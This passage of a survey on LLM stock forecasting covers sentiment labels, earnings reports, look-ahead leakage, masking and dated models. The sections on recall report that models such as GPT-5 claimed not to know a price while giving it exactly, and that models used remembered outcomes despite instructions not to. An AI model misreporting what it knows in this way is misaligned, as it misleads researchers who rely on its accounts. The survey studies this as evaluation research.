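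The forecasts were scored with F1, which combines the share of a model's "up" calls that were right with the share of actual rises it caught. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.56. The best combination was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with FinBERT's labels. It scored 0.564, compared with 0.541 without any news, but repeated training runs varied by more than that difference. Another network, PatchTST, did slightly worse with any single language model's labels than without them.

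The paper also reports AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen rise a higher score than a randomly chosen fall, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. FinBERT's labels raised the LSTM's AUC from 0.545 to 0.562. The text compares 0.562 with 0.521, the baseline of a different network, which makes the gain look more than twice as large.

In a related test, the LSTM with news had a hit rate of 57.5%. The test period has about 150 trading days, so with five stocks and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the margin of error is about ±4.7 points. The researchers don't report how often the five stocks rose. If the stocks rose on 53% of days, the LSTM's lead over always predicting a rise would be 4.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

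The combined model agreed with human readers more often than FinBERT did, 79.1% against 69.6%, but the LSTM's forecasts scored higher with FinBERT's labels. One reason may be that readers judge the tone of a headline, while a price responds to the difference between the news and what investors expected. A record profit is good news in tone but can still push the stock down if investors had expected a larger one. Zhang and Zhang note that strong job figures may raise share prices across the market when inflation is falling, but lower them when investors fear that the central bank will raise interest rates. They cite work that labels each item by its likely effect on the price, so cheerful news with no likely effect counts as neutral.

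## Reading filings and financial statements

Much of the news that moves a share price comes from a company's accounts. US companies publish these in a 10-Q report for each of the first three quarters and a longer 10-K for the full year, and most discuss them with analysts on a conference call. An LLM can use the figures in these reports (the fundamentals), the text around them or the transcript of the call. For example, Zhang and Zhang describe a system that asks a GPT-3 model 27 fixed questions about each 10-K, each answered with a score from 0 to 100, and uses the scores to rank stocks.

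Fundamentals are poorly suited to weekly forecasts because a company publishes new accounts in only one of a quarter's 13 weeks. In the other 12, the input is the same as the week before and the market has had time to react to it. Ratios such as price to earnings change every week, but only because the price changes, so they mostly repeat information about past returns. Fundamentals could still help if a forecaster can predict results before they come out, if prices take several days to adjust to a new report, or if companies with certain kinds of accounts earn slightly higher returns all year round.

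### The days after an earnings report

Ni, Meng and colleagues (*Harnessing Earnings Reports for Stock Predictions*, 2024) fine-tuned small open models to forecast a stock's direction on the day after an earnings announcement. The correct answer was "Long" if the stock closed above its opening price that day and "Short" otherwise. When a company reports in the evening, this leaves out the jump at the next opening, which nobody can trade on. The 8,556 examples came from S&P 500 companies and averaged 12,375 tokens. Each contained growth figures from the company's financial statements and the transcript of its earnings call. A fuller version added the past week's returns, analysts' recommendations and the earnings surprise, the gap between reported and expected earnings.

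The researchers used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation), a lower-memory version of the LoRA method FinGPT used. QLoRA stores the model's original parameters, which LoRA leaves unchanged, in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16.

The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had a hit rate of 57.3%, against 49.4% for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low. On the shorter inputs, GPT-4's hit rate was only 36.3%, yet its Matthews correlation was slightly positive, which would normally mean a hit rate of about 50%. Most likely, many of its answers were neither "Long" nor "Short" and counted as errors.

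Ni and colleagues do not report the base rate, but the three scores they give for Phi-3-medium are consistent with each other only if about half the stocks rose. The 57.3% is therefore about 7 points better than always answering "Long". It is also the best of eight results, which averaged 55.0%. The average without the earnings surprise and the other additions was 54.7%, so these hardly helped.

The paper doesn't report the size or dates of the test set. If the test set held a tenth of the examples, the margin of error on the 57.3% would be at least ±3.3 percentage points. If the researchers split the examples at random, the models could also have learned which way the market moved on a test day from other companies' training examples.

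Small models may also use earnings figures poorly. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, gave six models with 0.5 to 7.6 billion parameters artificial earnings announcements and reversed one feature at a time. In five of the models, changing the tone of the commentary moved the forecast more than changing whether earnings beat expectations, even though the commentary contained no information. The stock's price movement over the past 20 days also affected the forecast more than the earnings surprise did in five of the six. Fine-tuning on real returns might correct this, but the study did not test that.

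The best evidence at a one-week horizon comes from *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026). Brini collected 412,248 calls from 2004 to 2026 and used small language models to convert them into embeddings, with a new model for each year trained on no text from later years. A simple regression then forecast each stock's return relative to the market from the embeddings, past returns and company size. The forecast period began at the first market close at least an hour after the call started, so much of the initial reaction was already over.

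Forecasts from past returns and size alone had a rank correlation of 0.026 with actual returns over the next five trading days. Adding the text of the call raised this to 0.043. By the formula that links correlations to hit rates, that is an improvement from 50.8% to 51.4%. The gain is probably real, since it is statistically significant and the test covers 13 years, but it applies only to the week after a call. Over the following quarter, Brini could not distinguish the gain from zero. Counting positive and negative words with a financial dictionary gave about half the five-day gain.

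### Three and six months ahead

Elahi and Taghvaei avoided the problem of the unchanged input by forecasting further ahead. In *Combining Financial Data and News Articles for Stock Price Movement Prediction* (2024), they asked GPT and Llama models whether 20 heavily traded stocks would rise or fall over the next three and six months. Each prompt contained the last four quarters of accounts and up to six passages from recent news, which a search program chose by their similarity to a question such as "Should I invest in Apple Company in July 2022?"

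The best weighted F1 scores were 0.592 at three months, for GPT-3.5 without examples, and 0.591 at six months, for GPT-4 with two examples. These are not hit rates. For rises, F1 is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of "up" forecasts that were right and r is the share of actual rises that the model forecast. The weighted score averages this with the F1 for falls, in proportion to how often stocks rose and fell.

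A model's weighted F1 can be far from its hit rate. In the three-month test, 56.4% of the stocks rose, so a model that always answers "up" would have a hit rate of 56.4%. Its F1 would be 0.721 for rises and zero for falls, which gives a weighted F1 of only 0.407. One of the Llama 2 models behaved almost exactly like this, with a hit rate of 56.5% and a weighted F1 of 0.413. GPT-3.5's weighted F1 of 0.592 is therefore not comparable to another study's 59% hit rate.

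Elahi and Taghvaei also report that GPT-3.5 was right 60.4% of the time at three months, 4 points better than always answering "up". With 120 test prompts, the margin of error is at least ±8.8 points, and 60.4% was the best result from 18 combinations of model and number of examples. They call the results statistically stable because repeated runs gave similar scores, but repeating the same 120 prompts measures only how much a model's answers vary.

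The six-month result is harder to interpret because the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about how many stocks rose. According to the text, 70.1% did, in which case always answering "up" would beat GPT-4's 58.9% by 11 points. But the hit rates in the table are only possible if about 56% rose, the same as at three months. One Llama 3 model also has identical scores for both horizons in all seven columns. The researchers may have scored some of the six-month forecasts against three-month outcomes.

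### News at one month, fundamentals later

In *AI in Investment Analysis*, Papasotiriou, Sood and colleagues at JPMorgan (2024) compared news and fundamentals. They had GPT-4 rate every S&P 500 company at the start of each month from January 2022 to June 2024, on a five-step scale from Strong Sell to Strong Buy, with separate ratings for the next 1, 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. The version of GPT-4 they used had training data that ended before the first rating, so recall of the outcomes is unlikely to have helped it.

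Every version of the prompt included 13 numbers about past prices. Some added summaries of the past month's news, a score from −5 to 5 for how positive the news was, or four quarters of fundamentals. The model's ratings were best with news summaries at one month and with fundamentals from three to twelve months. Wall Street analysts did best at the longest horizons. This order makes sense, since news loses its value quickly and accounts describe slower changes. The researchers left the one-month results, the closest to a weekly forecast, out of their main comparison because they consider that horizon too short to be useful.

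The scoring makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Papasotiriou and colleagues sorted the stocks into five equal groups by return and matched each group to a rating. The error is the number of steps between the predicted rating and the rating matched to the stock's group, so a Strong Buy on a stock in the worst group is wrong by four. The table gives the average error over 3, 6 and 12 months, along with three simple rules that the paper does not include.

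| Rating method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always Hold | 1.20 |
| Always Moderate Buy | 1.40 |
| GPT-4, fundamentals and news scores | 1.417 |
| GPT-4, fundamentals | 1.421 |
| GPT-4, past prices only | 1.447 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 1.491 |
| GPT-4, news scores | 1.496 |
| Wall Street analysts | 1.570 |
| Random ratings | 1.60 |

Always answering Hold has a lower error than every method, because Hold is never wrong by more than two steps. A method can therefore reduce its error just by giving fewer extreme ratings. The researchers found that news made GPT-4's ratings more positive, which would raise the error even if the news helped GPT-4 rank the stocks. GPT-4 may also have given more cautious ratings at some horizons than at others. A rank correlation between ratings and returns at each horizon would avoid this problem.

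### Forecasting earnings instead of prices

The best-known result on LLMs and financial statements is about earnings, not share prices. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement, without its name or any dates, and asked whether earnings per share would rise the following year. The test covered 150,678 company-years from 1968 to 2021.

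The prompt had GPT-4 follow an analyst's usual steps by describing notable changes, calculating financial ratios and interpreting them before making a forecast. Its forecasts were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a neural network that the researchers trained on 59 accounting measures and 52.9% for logistic regression. On a smaller set of companies that analysts cover, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time with the detailed prompt and 52% with a simple one, while forecasts that analysts made in the month after the results were right 53% of the time.

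Earnings rose in 55.5% of the full sample and about as often in the smaller one, so GPT-4's 60% accuracy beat always forecasting an increase by about 5 points. The analysts did worse than that rule, which makes GPT-4's result look more impressive than it is.

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had recognised the companies. It guessed the right name in 0.07% of cases and the right year in 3%. It was also 59.0% accurate on 2023 earnings, which companies published after its training cutoff. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) argues that small samples like this can't separate skill from memory. The neural network is better evidence because it learned only from the five years before each forecast. It reached almost the same hit rate, so the accounts alone contain enough information for about 60% accuracy.

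Levy (2024) challenges this line of research more broadly in *Caution Ahead*, finding that LLMs reason poorly with numbers and that look-ahead bias may account for much of their apparent skill in finance. The poor numerical reasoning is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 analyses the statements as an accountant would, but it doesn't invalidate a hit rate that holds up on anonymised data.

Newer models have scored higher, but on an easier question. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested forecasts of whether quarterly earnings per share would be higher than a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% right for periods before its training cutoff and 80% for periods after it. Always forecasting growth would have scored 77% and 72%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.3% after its cutoff, only about 2 points better than always forecasting growth.

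A correct earnings forecast does little to predict next week's share price if investors already expect the same earnings. Kim and colleagues tested the forecasts against share prices by buying the stocks with the most confident forecasts of higher earnings and betting against those with the most confident forecasts of lower earnings. The portfolio earned 0.84% a month after adjusting for the market and five other known return patterns. If the two sides contributed equally, each added about 0.1% a week. For a stock whose weekly moves have a standard deviation of 5%, that is equivalent to correctly forecasting whether the stock beats the market about 50.8% of the time.

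### Figures that were not yet public

Point-in-time data show what investors could have read on each past date. By contrast, ordinary databases often list accounts under the last day of the quarter, although companies publish them weeks later, and often replace old figures when a company corrects them.

The first problem is that a prompt can include financial figures from before the company published them. The sample prompt in Elahi and Taghvaei's paper may do this. Its newest accounts for Amazon are dated June 2022 and list revenue of $121.23 billion and a share price of $106.21, the closing price on 30 June. Amazon did not publish that revenue until 28 July. The prompt gives no forecast date, but in the paper's example about Apple, a question about July 2022 comes with news from May and June. If the Amazon question also covered the start of July, the model had the revenue figure about four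 weeks early.

In a weekly backtest, the same mistake would affect the forecasts made on four Fridays.

| Date in 2022 | What investors knew | What the backtest would include |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Accounts up to March | Accounts up to March |
| 1, 8, 15 and 22 July | Accounts up to March | Accounts up to June |
| 28 July, after the close | Accounts up to June | Accounts up to June |

The forecast of 22 July would benefit most. Analysts had expected Amazon to report revenue of about $119 billion, and its shares rose about 10% on 29 July, the day after the results. The model's prompt would have included part of the reason for that rise a week before investors learned it.

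The prompt also contains figures that were adjusted later. It gives Amazon's loss per share for the March quarter as $0.378, but Amazon originally reported $7.56, because it did not split each share into 20 until June 2022. This does no harm in a question about July, but in a question about February 2022 the same data would give a recent share price of $166.72 when the shares were trading at around $3,000. Companies usually split their shares after a large rise, so adjusted figures can be a clue to what happened next.

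Restatements, which correct the accounts themselves, can leak more. Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million in February and cuts the figure to $20 million in November after finding an error. A database that keeps only the latest figure will put $20 million into a backtest for March, eight months before the correction. Brini's earnings surprises come from a file that includes restatements, although the return forecasts don't use them. Earnings call transcripts have a similar problem, because the service that supplied Brini's holds an average of 3.2 versions of each call and revises them for weeks.

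Papasotiriou and colleagues handled dates better by including the filing date of each report. In their example, Apple filed its accounts for the quarter ending in September 2021 on 29 October, but the earnings per share for that quarter are wrong. The table gives $1.176, but dividing the table's net income by its number of shares gives $1.25. As a result, earnings per share appear to fall by 10% from the previous quarter instead of about 5%. Apple files no separate report for its fourth quarter, so the software probably derived the figure incorrectly from the annual report.

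Waiting before using reported results is a simple precaution against late publication. Kim and colleagues formed their portfolios on 30 June, although the companies had published their results by the end of March, and the FinGPT researchers waited three weeks after publication. Waiting does not protect against restatements, because the corrected figure replaces the original under the old date.

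## When the model already remembers the outcome

An LLM's training text contains news about a company and later articles about what its shares did next. In a backtest on a period that this text covers, the model may therefore repeat an outcome instead of forecasting it. This kind of look-ahead leakage is called recall. Correct dates on the documents in the prompt don't prevent it, because the leak comes from the model's parameters.

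Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020 it announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. A model trained on the months of newspaper coverage that followed learns that the shares surged after the announcement. If a researcher later gives it the loan headline and asks whether the news is good for the stock, it may answer "good" because of the headline or because it remembers the surge. The answer is the same either way, so the hit rate can't show which one the model relied on.

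Remembering outcomes does not necessarily improve a model's forecasts, though. ChatGPT scored close to chance on the Twitter collections from 2014 to 2020, although its training text covered those years. So a researcher needs to know both whether the model remembers the outcomes and whether that memory affects its forecasts.

### Asking for the outcome without the news

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) addresses both questions using Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated training cutoff of December 2023. The same researchers later fine-tuned Qwen to correct extrapolation.

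Their test for memory is a query with a company's name, its ticker and a date, and nothing else. It asks whether the closing price went up or down from the previous trading day, and the model may answer only "up", "down" or "unknown". An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one, and the researchers read these probabilities directly. They call the sum of two of them Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

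LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means that the model picks a direction, and a LAP near 0 means that it outputs "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so any direction it picks can only come from training. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

The researchers ran the query for 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Llama put almost all the probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23%. The yearly average LAP peaked at roughly 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy coverage of share prices. For 2024, after the cutoff, none of the 7,806 queries had a LAP above 0.0001.

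A high LAP means the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. In the half of cases with the higher LAP, the average next-day return was about 0.6 percentage points higher when Llama was certain of "up" than when it was certain of "down", while daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3%. If returns are normally distributed and Llama's accuracy didn't depend on the size of the move, it got the direction right about 54% of the time. Most of its memories were much less reliable than the one about Kodak.

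### Does the memory reach the forecast?

To answer this, Gao and colleagues had Llama rate each headline as good, neutral or bad for the stock, scored as 1, 0 and −1. They then fitted an equation for the next day's return:

return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP)

The equation also accounts for each company's and each day's average return. The coefficient a measures how strongly the rating predicts returns when Llama recalls nothing, and c, the interaction term, measures how much stronger the prediction is when LAP is 1. If the ratings came only from reading the headline, they should be equally useful whether or not Llama remembers the day, and c should be zero. A positive c suggests that memory is improving the predictions.

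Without LAP in the equation, each one-step increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With LAP included, the difference was 0.14 points when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points when LAP was 1. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points, about a third of the original 0.21. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later, the same increase in LAP strengthened the relationship by about 12%.

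The size of the memory effect is uncertain because LAP is far from random. LAP was highest in 2020, when prices were volatile and headlines may have moved them more for reasons unrelated to memory. The equation removes each day's average return but assumes that the strength of price reactions to news stays constant, so c may partly reflect stronger reactions in 2020. Fitting the equation separately for each year would test this.

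The interaction was not significant in 2024, which the paper presents as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because LAP hardly varied that year and the regression could not have detected an interaction of any plausible size. LAP also collapsed right after the cutoff, which is better evidence that the query measures memory.

LAP also depends on the model answering "unknown" only when it doesn't know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that models often answer "unknown" when they do know. They built FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, including month-end share prices, inflation figures and interest-rate decisions. For each numerical fact, the models chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. The main scores exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value,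 which makes the chance score about 27%.

GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts but chose the option "I know this value" for only 38%. When it answered that it didn't know, it still chose the right value 61% of the time. The gap was largest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but answered that it knew the value only 5% of the time. A test like LAP could therefore miss much of what GPT-5 remembers. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept answering that it knew the facts until early 2023. Some of the high LAP values for 2022 therefore probably reflect false memories, which would make the estimated effect of recall too small.

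Month-end prices are a particular problem for weekly backtests because a model that remembers them can raise its hit rate without remembering any single week. Suppose a month has four weeks whose returns are independent, normally distributed and equally volatile. Someone who knows only whether the stock rose over the month, and forecasts that direction every week, will be right in two thirds of the weeks on average. GPT-5's knowledge is much patchier than that, but it can still raise a weekly hit rate.

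### Earnings announcements with and without names

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested actual trading decisions on the 56 stocks from the earlier benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. The events come from 2020, 2022 and January to early November 2026. One of the two tests lasts less than a week, and the other lasts longer.

The first test covers 598 earnings announcements. At the close two trading days before the price could react to the results, an agent chose to buy the stock, bet against it or do nothing. Any trade started at the next opening and ended at the close on the day of the reaction. The second test covers 409 price falls of at least 3% on bad news. The agent chose what to do after each fall, and any trade started at the next opening and lasted 20 trading days.

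Four models made every decision twice. In the named version, the prompt included the ticker and dates. In the blind version, Wang replaced the company with a code, masked names, products and years in the headlines, and rescaled the prices. An automatic search of 4,830 blind prompts found no remaining tickers, company names or dates. A company's name can help a model use general knowledge about the company or remember the outcome. Only the help from remembering the outcome should disappear after the training cutoff, so Wang compared the two versions before and after the cutoff.

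Wang also tested simple rules on the same events, such as always buying or following the stock's trend over the previous 20 days. The strongest was a logistic regression on the numerical inputs, without the headlines.

| Earnings test | Before the model's cutoff | After it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, given only ticker and dates: hit rate | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent, named: hit rate | 58% | 45% |
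| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent, named: return per announcement, in basis points | +32.6 | −25.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent: named minus blind alpha, in basis points | +30.3 | −22.0 |

The first row is the most direct measure of recall. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the ticker, the sector, the date and whether the company would report before the market opened or after it closed, with no news or prices. It correctly predicted the stock's direction for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff. Over all 598 announcements it scored 57.9%, while the best agent that could read headlines and the other inputs scored 54.5%. Every prompt in the earnings test, apparently including this one, contained an instruction not to use anything the model remembered about later events.

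The hit rate of 59.2% on the 461 announcements before the cutoff is about four standard errors above 50%. The fall to 53.3% is less certain, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and the difference between the two hit rates is just 1.2 standard errors. GPT-5.6 Luna's trades are clearer evidence, since all 173 announcements it traded on came before the cutoff.

A model's memory of an outcome does not necessarily affect its trades. GPT-5.6 Luna's ordinary agents earned almost the same with and without the stock's name, with a difference of less than 7 basis points per announcement both before and after the cutoff. Gemini's multi-step agent, which analysed the stock in stages before deciding, relied much more on the name. Before the cutoff, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with the name and 1.4 without it. After the cutoff, it lost money with the name.

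### No agent beat the simple bets

Most agents bought before nearly every earnings announcement they traded on. Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements. The agents' profits therefore depended mainly on how well buying worked in each period. Always buying earned 71.2 basis points per announcement after costs in 2020, 4.1 in 2022 and −32.6 in 2026.

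The agents' hit rates ranged from 47.3% to 54.5%. With 598 announcements, a hit rate needs to reach 54.2% to be statistically significant, and only a few named versions reached it. The logistic regression had a hit rate of 53.8%. Its alpha was higher than the multi-step agent's for every model, named or blind, but none of these differences was significant.

The results after bad news were similar. Buying every stock that fell beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 trading days, mostly because of 2020. Gemini's multi-step agent judged 368 of 385 falls (96%) to be larger than the news justified and bought those stocks, so it earned about the same. Other agents bought fewer, but their picks did no better than buying every stock that fell.

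In this second test, the evidence of recall is mixed. Some agents picked better stocks when they had the names, but the advantage didn't shrink after the cutoff as it had in the test before earnings. Knowing which company fell may be useful in itself. Recall more likely explains the agents' warnings of a further 10% fall, because names improved these greatly mainly in the 2020 crash. In that period, given a randomly chosen stock that fell further and one that didn't, Gemini's agent rated the first as more likely to fall 73% of the time with names and 57% without.

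Wang also kept a separate test set of 75 announcements and 53 falls from July 2026 on, after every model's cutoff. No agent reliably made money on either. These samples are too small to rule out a modest edge, because a hit rate on 75 announcements must exceed 62.7% to be significant. All 56 companies are also large and still listed, which makes buying after bad news look safer than it is.

### Masking the company

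The blind version is an example of masking, which removes names and other clues so that the model can't connect the text to an outcome. Glasserman and Lin proposed it for headlines in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). They expected GPT-3.5's backtest results to get worse without the names, because it could no longer rely on memory. The results improved instead. They concluded that GPT-3.5's knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, and that this distraction effect outweighed any gain from memory.

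Masking can fail to hide the company, and it can remove information that is legitimately useful for forecasting. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on earnings call transcripts in *Anonymization and Information Loss*. After a standard program replaced names and numbers with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.9% of transcripts. This fell to 9.0% when an LLM masked and rewrote the text, checked whether the company was still recognisable, and tried again if it was.

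The information lost through masking is harder to deal with. An announcement of 10,000 job cuts may be a bad sign for a struggling retailer and a good one for a very profitable technology company. After masking, both become the same sentence about an unnamed company cutting an unspecified number of jobs.

To measure how much predictive power masking removes, Wu and colleagues used calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after the cutoff of every model they tested, so recall couldn't give the original text an advantage. When GPT-4o-mini scored the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in its risk score was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a credit downgrade, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for the two masked versions. Masking also made sentiment scores for calls and headlines less predictive of returns.

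Part of a named agent's lead over a blind one in a backtest may come from legitimate knowledge of the company rather than from remembering the outcome. Comparing results from before and after the training cutoff, as Wang does, deals with this problem. A blind test alone may underestimate what a model could do in live use, where it would see the company's name.

### Telling the model to ignore what came later

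Many backtests simply tell the model to answer as of a past date. Qian and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to assume it was the last day of the previous month. The share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

When prompted to answer as of 31 December 2020, GPT-5 wrote that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave $55.51, which was exactly right. In a backtest, a researcher who read only the answer would count this remembered price as a forecast.

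The instruction changed the claims differently for different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome more often with the date (46%) than without it (37%), but its accuracy was again almost the same. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions more broadly, on nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and also found that they don't work.

Keeping only the cases where a model says it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. For GPT-5, this filter would keep 46% of the facts from before its knowledge ends in mid-to-late 2024, and GPT-5 was right about 75% of those. It was right on 33% of later facts, which it could not have remembered.

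### Testing after the cutoff

Testing a model only on dates after its training cutoff rules out recall, provided the researcher has the right cutoff. Companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against treating them as guarantees. A model's knowledge may run a few months past the stated date. The release date is a safer limit because most models' parameters don't change after release. Even then, the company can add newer information to the hidden instructions that come with each prompt.

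In the FinDendro tests, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff and Llama 3.3's ended ten quarters before its own, so the stated dates were safe. But the tests covered only economic figures and share prices, and a model's training data may include later events of other kinds. Testing only on data from after a model's release avoids this risk but can mean losing about a year of data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 11 months after its stated cutoff, and Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, a year after its own.

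Data after the cutoff are scarce even without this wait. The newest and probably most capable models have the least, so they are the hardest to test.

### Models trained only on dated text

Training a separate model for each year also allows a long test without recall. *DatedGPT* is a family of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly training data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The researchers sorted web pages by the date a web crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

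Training a model to follow instructions can also leak later information, because researchers usually have a modern LLM write the practice questions and answers. DatedGPT used one, but limited it to words from a document of the right year and a list of common function words. The paper also checked that each model predicted news headlines less and less well after its cutoff, as expected if it had no knowledge of later events.

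They then had each model rate headlines from the following year, 61,290 in total between 2014 and 2024. For comparison, the 2024 model rated the headlines from all years, including ones whose outcomes might be in its training text. They did the same with two other families of dated models, ChronoGPT and the 4-billion-parameter PIT-4B. The table shows how many basis points higher the next day's return was when the rating was one standard deviation higher.

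| Model family | Rated by the previous year's model | Rated by the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 5.8 | 0.0 |

In DatedGPT, ratings from models that could not recall the outcomes kept most of their predictive value. A portfolio that bought stocks with good ratings and bet against those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 with these dated models, compared with 3.65 with the 2024 model. DatedGPT reports no results after trading costs.

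They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. To get it, they split the 2024 model's rating into the dated model's rating and the difference between the two, then estimated how well the difference predicts returns. This is mathematically the same as testing whether the 2024 model's rating adds anything once the dated model's rating is known. A second model with no memory of the outcomes would usually add something too, because two imperfect models make different mistakes and their average is better than either alone. The premium therefore doesn't show that recall accounts for nearly all the value of the ratings.

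The gap between 28.3 and 33.0 is therefore a better guide to the effect of recall, though it may still be too large, since the 2024 model scored slightly better on general language tests. Qian and colleagues tested three dated model families, including the 2014 version of DatedGPT, on financial facts. All scored between 25% and 30%, about chance level, on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. Models this small seem to remember few exact figures, so they are better suited to measuring how much news helps prediction without recall than to measuring how much a large model remembers.

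Models of this size can rate a headline, but they can't analyse a long filing or weigh a week of news as a large commercial model can. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train, and training a model of the largest size separately for each test year would take far more.

### Correcting a large model's output

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, keep the large model and change its word probabilities instead. They fine-tune one small model on the information to be forgotten, such as events after 2010, and another on the information to be kept. Each model gives every possible next word a score, and they combine the scores like this:

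corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1 and the forget model gives a word ten times the probability that the keep model does, the correction makes that word ten times less likely relative to words that get the same probability from both small models. Those words keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the large model should keep most of its ability.

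The main financial test used Gemma 3, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, and 41 large takeovers that it remembered, such as Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. The prompt set the date to the end of the previous year and asked which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. After the correction, Gemma named the real targets significantly less often. The formula above lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 77.9% to 77.6%, while a stricter version that blocks certain words completely lowered it to 75.1%.

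Merchant and Levy also made Gemma forget how Southwest and United had performed from 2014 to 2016, which changed the airline stocks it recommended. A backtest instead requires the model to forget newer information and keep the older.

They have not tested the method on a backtest of share returns, which would be much harder. Someone can list 41 takeovers, but a weekly backtest would require the model to forget every stock's price moves after the forecast date, along with all the articles that mention them. The date also moves forward every week, so a test over several years would probably need many pairs of small models. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models predict a bullet point where the large model is about to write a company's name, the correction can be meaningless.

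### What survives without recall

Language models can still distinguish good news from bad after their training cutoff. In 2024, after Llama 3.3's cutoff, a one-step increase in its headline rating was associated with a 0.44% higher next-day return, about twice the 0.21% in the 2012–2023 backtest. One year of data is too little to show that the ratings had improved, but there is no sign that they depended mainly on memory. Results from the dated models and from Lopez-Lira and Tang's test, which used headlines from after GPT-4's cutoff, are consistent with this.

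The surviving edge is small. If returns in the DatedGPT test varied as much as those in the Llama test, an edge of 28.3 basis points corresponds to a next-day hit rate of about 52.1%, and the 2024 model's 33.0 basis points correspond to about 52.4%. Recall therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points in this test. Little of this next-day drift lasts into the following week.

The evidence is much worse for predicting news that has not come out yet. In Wang's tests before earnings announcements, the clearest success came from GPT-5.6 Luna's memory, and the agents' profits otherwise followed the market. Given a ticker and a few dates, Luna was right 59.2% of the time, more than the 57.3% that Ni and colleagues reported for a model that read whole earnings reports. A hit rate in the high fifties from a backtest inside the training period is therefore no evidence of forecasting skill unless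 the researchers have also ruled out recall.

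## Forecasts for dates after the training cutoff

Researchers can test a model on dates after its training cutoff in two ways. They can record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes, which rules out both recall and retrieval leakage but produces only one week of data per week. Or they can wait until the dates have passed and replay them, giving the model only documents dated before each forecast. A replay is much faster, but the documents can still contain later information.

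### PriceSeer: 110 stocks, one date

*PriceSeer* gave six models the last 249 daily prices of 110 US stocks from 11 sectors and asked for the closing price 3, 5 (one week) and 10 trading days later. A forecast counted as a hit if the price moved in the predicted direction. The price data end around 7 November 2025, after all six models were released, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data.

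| Model | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 52% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| o3 | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 53% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 51% | 49% |
| Average | 60% | 53% | 51% |

The paper presents these averages as a sign that LLMs could forecast trends profitably. However, every forecast starts from the same date. The prompt uses a stock's whole price history, and the accompanying investment test buys at the last price in that history, so each stock provides one forecast per horizon.

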